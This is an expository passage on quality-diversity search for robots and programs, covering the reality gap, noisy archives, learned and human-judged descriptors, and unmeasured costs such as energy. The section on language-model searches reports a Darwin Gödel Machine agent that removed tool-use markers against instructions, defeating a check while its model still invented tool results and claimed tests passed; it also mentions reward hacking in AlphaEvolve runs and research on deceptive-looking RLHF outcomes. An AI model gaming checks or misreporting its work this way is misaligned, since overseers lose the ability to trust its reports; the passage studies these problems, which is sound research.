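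Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured the gap between simulation and reality on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two parameters controlled the gait, and the fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. They optimised the gait in simulation ten times and ran each winner on the real robot. The winners averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 millimetres in reality, so about two-thirds of the simulated distance was error. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so a designer who tested only one winner might have picked a good one and concluded that the simulator was accurate.

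With only two control numbers, the team could also map the possibilities thoroughly, using 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. The simulator modelled slipping feet and unstable gaits badly. Yet many controllers covered more than 900 millimetres in both settings, comparable to a hand-tuned gait. The simulator was good enough to find useful gaits, but choosing the highest simulated score led the search away from them.

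Their remedy, the transferability approach, estimates the simulator's error for each candidate:

1. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one candidate on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
2. They compare its real path with its simulated path.
3. From these comparisons, the program predicts the mismatch for every other candidate, using the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
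4. The search then selects for both a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.

Over 200 generations, this takes about ten trials on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that the resulting gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. The approach beat every alternative the team tried, including a search that ran entirely on the robot with 20 trials. It did not find the best possible gait, which covers about 1.5 metres in either setting.

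This is strong evidence that a few well-chosen real trials can reveal most of the error, at least on an easy problem. Mouret and colleagues note that theirs had only two parameters to optimise and many good solutions. The prediction also relies on a short descriptor of its own, so two gaits with the same distance, height and heading in simulation get the same predicted mismatch, even if only one of them slips on a real floor. Because the team defined mismatch by the robot's path, a gait could also match its simulation closely while overheating the motors.

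The search can also run without a simulator, as in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023). This removes simulation error, but energy use still doesn't affect the search unless somebody measures it, and the robot wears out during the search. A physical test can also be misleading if the laboratory differs from the place where the machine will work. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who tried to evolve a circuit that produces a steady 25-kilohertz signal. One circuit got a near-perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The fitness function sampled only two milliseconds of output, over which those signals looked stable. The researchers discovered the problem by using an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time.

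Luck causes a similar error when results vary between trials. If MAP-Elites tests each gait once and keeps the best score in each cell, it tends to collect lucky gaits. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the stored archive "illusory" and the one rebuilt from repeated tests "corrected", and warns that they can differ substantially. Descriptors can vary as well as fitness. In the study of terrains for legged robots, small changes in the robot's starting state sometimes gave very different descriptor values for the same controller on the same terrain.

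Retesting the archive helps, but *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) notes that a new solution with one lucky result can still displace one that has done well in many trials. It proposes retesting the archive throughout the run and giving every new solution as many trials as the median stored solution has had.

### Searches that use language models

In some recent searches, a language model writes the new candidates, which are computer programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. At each step, an agent picked from the archive edits its own code to make a new agent, which is then scored on a benchmark. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code and doesn't sort them by a descriptor, so the system is related to quality-diversity search but isn't a standard example of it. Its fitness measure, like a descriptor,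 can leave out part of the true objective.

In one experiment, the team wanted to stop a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. It could then report that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the team had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent earned up to one point on each task for avoiding imitation. If it avoided imitation, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three tasks.

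Over 150 steps, the search found two promising agents. One scored 1.67 by improving its records of real tool use and removing invented results from the text. The other reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers with a different kind of record, despite instructions not to change them. The check therefore detected nothing, although the model was still inventing results.

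The score measured whether markers appeared in the text, while the team cared about whether the model had invented a result. A designer who took the highest score would have chosen the agent with the fault and rejected the one that partly fixed it. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of exploit was more common when agents could see the code, so hiding a check reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The exploit was visible in the edited code, which the archive preserves along with each agent's ancestry.

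The main experiment was more encouraging. The search used only the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. That agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark the search had not used, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The improvement was therefore largely real. But both benchmarks test whether code works, so an agent could do well on both while writing code that is hard to read or insecure.

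Similar trouble arises with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run evaluated about 2,500 designs. Before a large run, the team would do a small one, check the results on measures withheld from the search, and work out why these lagged behind the measures being optimised. They list unintentional reward hacking as one cause of trouble.

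*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking was a constant problem for 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The designers added an automatic review that looks for flaws in the scoring before a run starts. Users found it helpful, but there is little evidence so far that it improves results.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a check to the search. After a program passes its evaluation, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The system bars flagged programs from becoming parents, so their exploits can't spread through the population. This helps, but the search now favours any exploit that the second agent fails to recognise.

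### Logging what the search never sees

These cases suggest that an audit of an archive should start by recording quantities that play no part in selection, for every candidate, including those the archive discards. A walking robot's log might include energy use, peak force on each leg, body orientation and which parts of the body touch the ground. When Cully and colleagues tested alternative descriptors, they had 63 quantities from their simulator to choose from, including body orientation. Logging orientation would have revealed the elbow-walking gait before anyone saw the video.

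Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping every controller that a search tries. A controller for the six-legged robot consists of 36 numbers, so at one byte per number, the 40 million controllers tried for each map used on the real robot would fit into about 1.4 gigabytes. Keeping them all lets the designer recover a gait that the archive discarded, or run old gaits again if somebody later thinks of another quantity that matters.

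A log contains only what somebody thought to record, and it repeats the simulator's mistakes. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. According to Lehman and colleagues, near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which aroused suspicion. These solutions used forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and sometimes came out as zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle stop. A log of the same force would have contained the same zeros. Important quantities therefore need a second, independent measurement, preferably on real hardware.

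### Comparing solutions within cells

The next step is to find out how much of each logged quantity the descriptor misses. Let $z_{ij}$ be the value for the $j$-th candidate in cell $i$, $\bar z_i$ the average for that cell and $\bar z$ the average over all candidates. The share of the variation that lies within cells is

$$W = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (z_{ij} - \bar z_i)^2}{\sum_{i,j} (z_{ij} - \bar z)^2}$$

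If $W$ is near 0, the cell largely determines the quantity. If it is near 1, the cell gives almost no information about it.

A large $W$ means that selection could change the quantity within cells, not that it has. To check whether it has, the designer can take the value of the stored candidate in each cell, subtract the average value of the discarded ones, and average the differences over the cells. The table applies both checks to the eight invented controllers from earlier, A to H, which share three cells.

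| Quantity | Share of variation within cells, $W$ | Stored minus discarded, fitness is distance | Stored minus discarded, fitness is low energy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy (J) | 67% | +102.5 | −64.2 |
| Peak impact (body weights) | 77% | +3.7 | −1.25 |

The descriptor misses most of the variation in both quantities. When distance is the fitness, the stored controllers are much worse than the discarded ones on both, so comparing the two groups makes the problem easy to detect.

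When low energy is the fitness, the search discards a gentler controller than the one it stores in two of the three cells, even though the stored controllers hit the ground less hard on average than the discarded ones. The designer should therefore list the best discarded candidates in each cell as well as comparing averages. For example, when distance is the fitness, replacing B, E and H with A, D and G would reduce distance by at most 14 per cent in any cell and cut average energy use from 150 to 43 joules.

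Both checks cover only candidates that the search produced. In a long run, the discarded candidates are mostly relatives of the stored ones, so if an early ancestor was wasteful, nearly every gait in a cell may be wasteful too. $W$ will then be small and the stored gaits will look no worse than the discarded ones, even though much better gaits exist. A control run can reveal this by using the same descriptor and mutations but replacing stored solutions with new candidates at random. If the gaits in the normal archive use far more energy than those in the control, selection for fitness is the likely reason.

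Even a control run can't find low-energy gaits that mutation seldom produces. Running another search that directly rewards low energy, for only a few cells, would help show what is possible there.

### Following a quantity through the run

Comparing finished archives doesn't show when a problem began, so the designer should also plot each logged quantity over time. The energy study did this with several penalties that other researchers add to the reward to protect a robot or smooth its gait. Its own reward didn't contain these penalties, but they fell as energy use fell, so the designers could see that leaving them out had done little harm in that setting.

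In MAP-Elites, an average over the whole archive mixes changes within cells with the effect of filling new ones. Recording the change at each replacement isolates the changes within cells. If a 130-joule gait replaces a 40-joule one, the log gains an entry of +90 whatever happens elsewhere in the archive. The designer should also look at the largest changes, since the average can be small even when a few changes are disastrous.

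Following ancestry can reveal problems that testing single candidates misses. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ofria tried to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a time and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

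Ofria then varied the inputs. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so many of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors.

His test failed as an audit because it also decided which programs survived. The same could happen to the agent that screens code for exploits. A designer who uses one logged quantity to reject candidates therefore needs to keep another out of selection. Even then, a designer who looks for trends in that second quantity will miss a fault that was present from the first generation, because the fault won't cause a change in the log.

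### Inspecting solutions by eye

People can notice faults that nobody thought to log. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. Some creatures scored well simply by being tall, so he changed the fitness to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Scores for some creatures then rose nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole and were toppling over, which swung the foot into the air without a jump.

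The solutions most worth inspecting are those with suspiciously high scores, in cells that should be empty, or with extreme values in the log. It also helps to watch a random sample, because a fault can be common without looking unusual in the data. If 5 per cent of gaits have a visible fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Watching all 60 for five seconds each takes five minutes. But in an archive of 13,000 gaits, 5 per cent is 650, and the sample could easily miss a rarer fault.

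The viewer also needs to know what a good solution looks like. In another story, Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The experimenters were delighted with the high scores until an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept the results.

Even an attentive viewer can be wrong if the picture leaves something out. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment where people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to sit between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Energy use and gearbox strain are harder to make visible, so inspection can't replace the log.

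## Adding the missing quantity to the descriptor

If logged energy use varies widely among gaits in the same cell, the designer can add it to the descriptor. A low-energy gait and a high-energy one then occupy different cells and no longer compete. This keeps the low-energy gait in the archive, but the search still doesn't favour it.

### Energy cells for the eight controllers

MAP-Elites kept controllers B, E and H from the invented example when distance was both the fitness and the descriptor. Suppose the designer also divides energy use into six bands of 50 joules. The grid now has 18 cells, and the eight controllers fall into six of them.

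| Distance | Energy | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | 0–50 J | A | A |
| 0–1 m | 50–100 J | B | B |
| 1–2 m | 0–50 J | C, D | D |
| 1–2 m | 100–150 J | E | E |
| 2–3 m | 50–100 J | F, G | G |
| 2–3 m | 250–300 J | H | H |

A designer who needs a robot to cover 1.5 metres can now choose D, which uses 40 joules, whereas the old archive had nothing below 130. G also stays in the archive when H is added, so if G's stride was the way to reach four metres, the search can still build on it.

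The wasteful controllers also survive. E and H hold two of the six filled cells, so a third of new candidates will be mutated copies of them. Average energy use across the archive is 97 joules, which is below the old archive's 150 but above the 84 expected from picking one controller at random in each distance cell. Biasing the search towards frugal gaits would require changing the fitness function or keeping a Pareto front within each cell.

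The archive has also lost the gentle controllers, C and F. Each shared a cell with a controller that went 0.1 metres further and hit the ground much harder. The gentlest remaining controller that covers 1.5 metres has a peak impact of 3.5 body weights, although the search had found one with 2.0. Replacing a controller within a cell can now raise energy use by no more than the width of a band, 50 joules, but it can still raise peak impact by any amount.

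Narrower energy bands would separate controllers with different impacts only by luck. With 20-joule bands, F and G would fall into different cells and F would survive, but C and D would still compete for the same cell. Adding impact to the descriptor, in ten bands each one body weight wide, would keep all eight controllers in a grid of 180 cells.

The designer can't use the standard measures to choose between these descriptors. Coverage falls from 100 per cent to 33 and then 4, even though each archive contains everything in the one before it. The QD-score rises from 5.7 to 10.7 and then 14.7, but only because there are more filled cells to add up.

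In novelty search, adding energy to the descriptor can make matters worse. A and H tied for the highest novelty when the descriptor was distance alone. If it also includes energy, with 50 joules counting as much as one metre, A scores 0.87 and H scores 3.11. H, the most wasteful controller, is now by far the most novel because no other uses nearly as much energy, so the search will breed from it and reward its descendants for using even more. The designer can reduce this effect by treating all energy values above some limit as equal. A limit of 150 joules lowers H's score to 1.19.

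### How the number of cells grows

Each new dimension multiplies the number of cells. With ten bands per dimension, a descriptor of two numbers needs 100 cells and a descriptor of six needs a million. Adding energy use at five levels to the map for Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot would increase it from 15,625 cells to 78,125, and adding peak impact, also at five levels, would increase it to 390,625. With the same budget of 20 million, the average number of evaluations per cell would fall from 1,280 to 51.

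Adding more numbers to the descriptor soon exhausts memory. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* calculates that a descriptor of 50 numbers, with only two levels each, would need a grid of more than $10^{15}$ cells. Even empty, that grid would take up 4 petabytes.

Most of the cells stay empty long before that point. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) ran MAP-Elites on a maze robot with descriptors that recorded its position at one, five or ten moments, using grids of 5,041, 59,049 and 1,048,576 cells. After 200,000 evaluations, the search had filled 72 per cent of the smallest grid, 9 per cent of the next and 0.5 per cent of the largest, or roughly 3,600, 5,300 and 5,200 solutions. The search stored more solutions in the two larger grids than in the smallest, but it had fewer chances to improve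 each one, because a new solution seldom lands in an occupied cell.

Weaker competition reduces fitness, but it also gives the search less opportunity to sacrifice the quantities that are still missing, so a designer who adds energy to the descriptor may incidentally slow the loss of gentleness. Using a separate grid for each quantity, as in the searches with two descriptors, avoids much of the growth in the number of cells. For the eight controllers, a three-cell distance grid and a six-cell energy grid would together keep every controller that the 18-cell grid keeps except A.

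### Fixing the number of cells

Vassiliades and colleagues' remedy is to choose the number of cells first and spread them over whatever space the descriptor defines. They call the algorithm CVT-MAP-Elites, after the centroidal Voronoi tessellation. A Voronoi tessellation divides a space around a set of points, so that each region contains everything closer to its own point than to any other. It is centroidal when each point is at the centre of its region. The program builds an approximate one before the search starts:

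1. It places $k$ points at random in descriptor space, where $k$ is the number of cells the designer wants.
2. It generates a much larger number of random samples and assigns each to its nearest point.
3. It moves each point to the average of the samples assigned to it.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the points are well spread.

The search then runs as usual, except that a new solution goes into the cell whose point is nearest to its descriptor.

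Vassiliades and colleagues compared this with the ordinary grid on a simulated six-legged robot. One descriptor was the usual six measures of foot contact, and the other three were 12, 24 and all 36 of the numbers that control the joints. The table gives the speed of the fastest gait on the undamaged robot, taken as the median of 20 runs.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells in the grid | Grid (m/s) | Voronoi, 10,000 cells (m/s) |
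|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 36 | Too many for memory | – | 0.44 |

Both methods used the same descriptors, so the loss of speed in the grid must come mainly from the number of cells. The team's explanation is that a smaller archive puts more selective pressure on performance, because each stored solution has to beat more rivals. With a single cell, the algorithm would optimise fitness alone.

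If the number of cells is fixed, adding a dimension to the descriptor lowers the resolution along each dimension. Spreading $k$ cells over $d$ dimensions gives roughly the detail of a grid with $k^{1/d}$ levels per dimension.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Cells with ten levels each | Levels each with 10,000 cells |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 4.6 |
| 7 | 10 million | 3.7 |
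| 12 | $10^{12}$ | 2.2 |
| 36 | $10^{36}$ | 1.3 |

If a designer adds energy to six measures of foot contact and keeps 10,000 cells, each of the six drops from 4.6 levels to 3.7. Energy also gets 3.7 levels, so if it ranges from 0 to 300 joules, two gaits that differ by about 80 joules can share a cell. Vassiliades and colleagues mention that the points that define the cells could be packed more densely along chosen dimensions. That would divide energy more finely but the other measures more coarsely.

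The descriptor of 36 numbers is the robot's entire genome. In a deterministic simulator, two solutions with the same descriptor are therefore identical, so the descriptor is complete by the exact definition. But with 1.3 levels per number, each cell contains many different gaits, and the search keeps only the fastest. A complete descriptor therefore protects a quantity only if the cells are fine enough to separate its values.

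Recording more detail doesn't always improve the archive either. In the maze, Vassiliades and colleagues tested the stored controllers in 16 new versions, each with a single open route to the goal. Archives built using only the position at the end of the trial contained a good controller for every version, as did those built using up to 500 positions. The longer descriptors mainly raised the share of stored controllers that got within 20 units of the goal, from 2 per cent to 3 or 4.

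Voronoi cells also need realistic samples. If the samples include routes that would require a robot to jump across the maze, many cells will represent behaviour that no controller can produce. This is a serious problem for very long descriptors. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses 2,560 numbers from a vision model as the descriptor and notes that it is hard to predict how much of such a space a system will cover. Quality falls if the system can reach too many cells, and diversity falls if it can reach too few.

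Another approach is to guide the search with a learned model instead of a value stored for each cell. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka and Chen, 2026) makes this change to CMA-MAE, a leading quality-diversity algorithm. When a descriptor has many dimensions, many solutions fall into the same cell and get the same value, so CMA-MAE's search stalls. The model can give similar solutions different values, which lets the search continue, and the new method outperformed CMA-MAE on the paper's benchmarks. It also lets a user supply a set of images in place of a hand-made descriptor.

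### AURORA

A designer can add a quantity by hand only if they know it matters. An algorithm that learns its own descriptor from recorded data might capture quantities the designer overlooked. The best-known example is AURORA, which Grillotti and Cully (2021) tested on three simulated robots in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*. AURORA uses an encoder, which compresses a large amount of data into a few numbers. Their encoder is half of an auto-encoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it with as little error as possible.

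The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs each new candidate and records raw data, such as a picture of the scene or the path of an object.
2. The encoder compresses the data, by default to ten numbers, which become the descriptor.
3. A candidate joins the archive if its descriptor is far enough from the nearest stored one. Otherwise it can replace a similar solution by being better.
4. At intervals, the program retrains the encoder on the data from every solution in the archive.
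5. It then recomputes all the stored descriptors with the new encoder.

The program retrains the encoder at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on. The gaps grow because the archive changes quickly at first and slowly later. It never resets the encoder, so each round refines what the encoder has already learned.

Since retraining changes the distances between descriptors, no fixed distance can define "far enough". AURORA adjusts the threshold $d$ at every iteration:

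$$d \leftarrow d\,\bigl(1 + K(n - N)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of stored solutions, $N$ is the number the designer wants, and $K$ is a small constant. If $K$ is 0.00001 and the archive has 1,000 solutions too many, the threshold rises by 1 per cent. Every ten iterations, the program empties the archive and refills it under the current threshold.

Over 20 runs per task, AURORA reached nearly as many final positions as a search that used final position as its descriptor. It also found variety that the hand-made descriptor missed. Using overhead pictures of a six-legged robot, it discovered a wider range of final body orientations, and in some runs the robot rolled onto its back. When a robot arm had to push an air-hockey puck, AURORA found more paths to each part of the table. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that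 its learned descriptors reduced performance very little compared with predefined ones.

The extra variety came with higher energy use. Fitness in the air-hockey task was the negative sum of squared joint speeds, a penalty on energy consumption. AURORA scored worse than the search with the hand-made descriptor when the two were compared on their best shot to each part of the table, probably because AURORA spread the same search effort over more kinds of shot.

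Novelty search, which ignored the fitness, scored even worse. The fitness in both the maze and air-hockey tasks was based on squared speeds, a rough approximation of energy, so this is fairly direct evidence that a search for diversity finds more wasteful solutions when nothing selects against waste. It is more relevant to the question than the reinforcement-learning experiments on four-legged robots.

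### Steering the descriptor towards a task

AURORA treats all variety in the recorded data as equally interesting. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) adds a way to concentrate on what a particular task needs. Its algorithm, RUDA, has no fitness function. Every ten iterations, it gives the archive to a task solver, a program that tries to do the task with the stored solutions and returns the ones it used. In a navigation task, these are the movements that brought the robot to its goal, and in a forward-movement task, they are the ten solutions that went furthest.

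RUDA keeps up to 200 of these useful solutions in a buffer and computes the relevance of a new candidate from its mean distance to the 15 nearest ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{\text{mean distance to the nearest useful solutions}}$$

It then multiplies all distances from the candidate by its relevance, $r$. Suppose a candidate needs a scaled distance of at least 1 from its nearest neighbour to enter the archive. If its mean distance to the useful solutions is 0.5, $r$ is 2, and an unscaled distance of 0.5 is enough. If the mean distance is 2, $r$ is 0.5, and the candidate needs an unscaled distance of 2. The archive therefore becomes denser near useful solutions.

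Over ten runs per task on a six-legged robot, RUDA reached its goals in fewer movements than AURORA, though a hand-made descriptor of final position needed the fewest. In the forward task, RUDA travelled further than both. RUDA's archive for that task had less variety of foot contact than AURORA's overall, but more among gaits that covered at least 1.4 metres.

A designer could use the same mechanism to favour energy-efficient gaits by writing a task solver that returns those that use the least energy per metre. This works only if the learned descriptor places efficient gaits apart from inefficient ones. Otherwise, an inefficient gait will be just as close to the useful solutions and get the same relevance.

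### What an encoder cannot recover

Whether the descriptor can separate them depends first on the data. Write $s(x)$ for everything the program records about solution $x$, and $E$ for the encoder. The descriptor is $b(x) = E(s(x))$, so for any two solutions

$$s(x) = s(y) \implies b(x) = b(y)$$

This is true of every encoder, however large or well trained. Retraining $E$ changes the descriptors of $x$ and $y$ in exactly the same way.

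In AURORA's maze task, for example, the program records one picture of the maze at the end of the trial. The picture contains 12,288 numbers but shows only where the robot stopped, so a robot that drove straight there and one that wandered for most of the trial produce the same picture. Energy affected this search only because the designers used it as the fitness measure.

The data often contains partial clues about the missing quantity. RUDA's encoder receives the robot's joint angles, position and orientation ten times a second for three seconds, a total of 540 numbers. Large, fast leg movements probably use more energy, so the descriptor may track energy use to some extent. But a leg that swings through the air can pass through the same angles as one that pushes hard against the ground, and the data includes no forces or torques. Ten samples a second also can't capture very rapid movement,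 so a foot that taps exactly ten times a second could appear not to move.

Recording the missing quantity may not be enough, because an auto-encoder that compresses its input to ten numbers keeps whatever helps most in rebuilding that input. If a designer added one number for energy to RUDA's 540, on a similar scale, leaving it out of the descriptor would barely increase the reconstruction error. Grillotti and Cully saw a similar effect in AURORA when they cut the descriptor to two numbers. The search still found a wide range of final positions but fewer body orientations, although the input pictures were the same.

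*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) starts with much fuller data. It describes a controller by its occupancy measure, which is how often the controller visits each combination of state and action, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. The actions are motor commands, so the input includes effort directly. In an environment the controller can fully observe, each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one controller that acts on the current state alone. The measure therefore determines the expected total of any quantity that depends on the state and action at each moment, including energy.

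AutoQD estimates this measure by applying a large set of random cosine functions to each state and action and averaging the results. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that distances between these averages approach a true distance between occupancy measures as the number of functions and trials grows. But the averages are far too long to serve as a descriptor, so AutoQD compresses them with a version of principal component analysis that finds the directions in which the stored controllers differ most, giving fitter controllers more weight. This step can leave energy out of the descriptor again, because it keeps information about energy only if energy varies along one of the chosen directions.

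On six simulated tasks with three runs each, AutoQD achieved the highest QD-score on expert-designed descriptors, ahead of both AURORA and a search that used those descriptors directly. However, compression can skew which behaviours the search finds. With a simulated two-legged walker, AutoQD overemphasised the foot joints and missed gaits that lift the legs fully. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, it filled much of the archive with controllers that slid forward slowly through subtle joint movements. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis did not report energy use separately, so it is unclear from their experiments how much of it the descriptor captured.

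*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) presents URSA, which learned varied gaits from real data, directly on a physical four-legged robot, without a hand-made descriptor. It beat the alternatives in three of five tests with real damage and five of nine in simulation. Still, a quantity such as gearbox wear can influence a descriptor learned this way only if some sensor responds to it.

### Descriptors from human judgements

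People can often tell that two behaviours differ in an important way without being able to define the difference. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, used this ability to train a descriptor. An evaluator looks at three solutions and decides which of the second and third is more like the first. A program converts each solution into a short list of numbers $z$ and learns the conversion by minimising

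$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is distance, $m$ is a fixed margin, and the evaluator has chosen the second solution. The result is zero once the third solution is further from the first than the second is, by at least $m$. As the search finds better solutions, the program collects new judgements on them and updates the descriptor.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, a maze robot and an image generator. For the arm, they counted every solution found during a run and scored it by the true position of the arm's end. The method reached a QD-score of 72.5, compared with 74.8 for a search given the position itself and 53.0 for the best version of AURORA. In the maze, the corresponding scores were 42.0, 42.7 and 40.0.

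In those two tests, the program answered each question instead of a person. It compared the solutions' positions, which made the results easy to check. The tests show that the method can recover a known descriptor from comparisons, but not what a person watching the robot would have noticed.

For images, the judgements came from a model trained on human comparisons. In a blind study with 50 people, 58 per cent preferred the method's sets of images and 32 per cent preferred the best of a batch of ordinary ones. Two-thirds thought the method's images were more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) described a similar approach at about the same time and found that its descriptors matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone.

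Similarity judgements can also remove a quantity such as energy use from a descriptor, because solutions that look alike can differ greatly in it. Suppose an evaluator sees three gaits and has to choose whether the second or the third is more like the first. The second follows the same path as the first but uses three times the energy, while the third uses as little energy as the first but goes somewhere else. An evaluator who attends to the path will choose the second. Training then moves the first two gaits closer together in the descriptor, even if the program had energy data that could have separated them.

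### Descriptors from language models

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a form of MAP-Elites for text. One language model writes a new story or opinion based on stored examples. Another judges whether the text is good and where it falls on a chosen scale, such as from romance to horror. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers determine the text's fitness and its cell.

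The method achieved higher QD-scores for opinions and short stories than all the alternatives tested. Its advantage was much smaller when people did the scoring, at 0.772 against 0.767 for a model that wrote many texts from fixed examples. People also rated that model's texts slightly higher on average. Human and AI judges agreed on a text's category 83 per cent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. The human judges were the researchers and some of their colleagues, who didn't know which method had produced each text.

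Two of the problems also occur in work with robots. Human and AI ratings of quality generally agreed, but the correlation dropped among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated highly and people did not. The other problem was that the measures left out something a writer would care about. In stories about a spy and a politician, the researchers used the hero's identity as the descriptor, and many of the stories neglected the interaction between the two characters, which nobody had specified.

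The paper suggests asking a language model which kinds of variety a person would want. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, do this for a simulated robot arm. Their stated goal is an archive that can meet requirements nobody specified in advance, such as picking up a mug by its handle. GPT-4o takes a description of the task in ordinary language and writes code for the fitness, a success test and the descriptors.

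The model proposes four moments in a trial and four quantities to measure, so that the search doesn't rely on one guess. For picking up a mug, the moments were the start, the first contact, the moment the mug left the table, and the end. The quantities were the gripper's position, its orientation, the mug's position, and which objects were touching. Each pairing of a moment with a quantity makes one descriptor, for a total of 16, each with its own grid. The model also proposes three fitness functions. The program tests each one briefly, then continues with the one that has produced the most successes.

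The table gives the average number of different successful movements over five runs.

| Task | Sixteen descriptors | One descriptor from the model | One descriptor from an expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up a mug | 403 | 145 | 6 |
| Open a drawer | 2,720 | 110 | 113 |
| Turn on a tap | 13,492 | 7,932 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 85,518 | 4,028 | 110 |

The totals exaggerate the gain in variety, because 16 grids can store far more solutions than one. Measured by the expert's descriptor, the method covered 376 cells for the mug, compared with 6 for the expert's search. The gap was smaller for the sliding task, at 141 cells against 110, and both searches filled all 85 cells for the tap. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's descriptor to overtake theirs on this measure in longer runs. Even so, the results on the two harder tasks are good evidence that several descriptors from a language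 model can be better than one from an expert when time is short.

The model can choose only from the quantities that the simulator's interface provides, which are positions, orientations, joint positions and contacts. The interface doesn't provide force or energy. If two grasps have the same positions and contacts at the chosen moments but press on the mug with different force, all 16 descriptors give them the same values. Asking the model what else it would measure would be an easy way to find gaps in the interface, though somebody would still have to add the sensors.

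A similar restriction applies to programs. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses a language model to label the strategies in database queries, so that a search can keep a variety of them. The model receives the question, a description of the database and the query, with instructions to describe the structure of the computation. It can predict from the structure that a query will be slow, but it receives no measurements of the query's running time or memory use.

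### Costs that judges cannot see

None of these experiments tested whether a judge notices a drawback that isn't visible in the material, and theory gives little reason to expect that one would. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to do what people rate highly, when those people see only part of what happens. They prove that, under certain conditions, training is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, puts excessive effort into making a good impression, or both.

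They also ask how much the ratings reveal about what people want if the designer knows exactly what each person could see. Sometimes the ratings reveal nearly everything, but in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains however much feedback the designer collects.

Their results concern the score that a system maximises, so applying them to descriptors is an inference. The ambiguity carries over most easily. If judges see only a video in which frugal and wasteful gaits look identical, they will give the same answers whether or not they care about energy, so training on those answers can't reveal whether they do. The danger of rewarding behaviour that looks better than it is is smaller for a descriptor, because similarity judgements don't favour any particular gait. That danger is no longer reduced when the judge also supplies the fitness, as in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*.

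A designer can measure how well judges notice differences in energy use before relying on them. In each trial, judges see three gaits that follow nearly the same path. One of the last two uses about as much energy as the first, and the other uses a very different amount. The designer asks which of the two is closer to the first in energy use. Judges who can't see the difference will be right about half the time, and their chance of getting 60 or more right in 100 independent trials is only about 3 per cent. If judges do notice the difference, the designer should repeat the test with the ordinary question about similarity, because they may still not consider the difference important.

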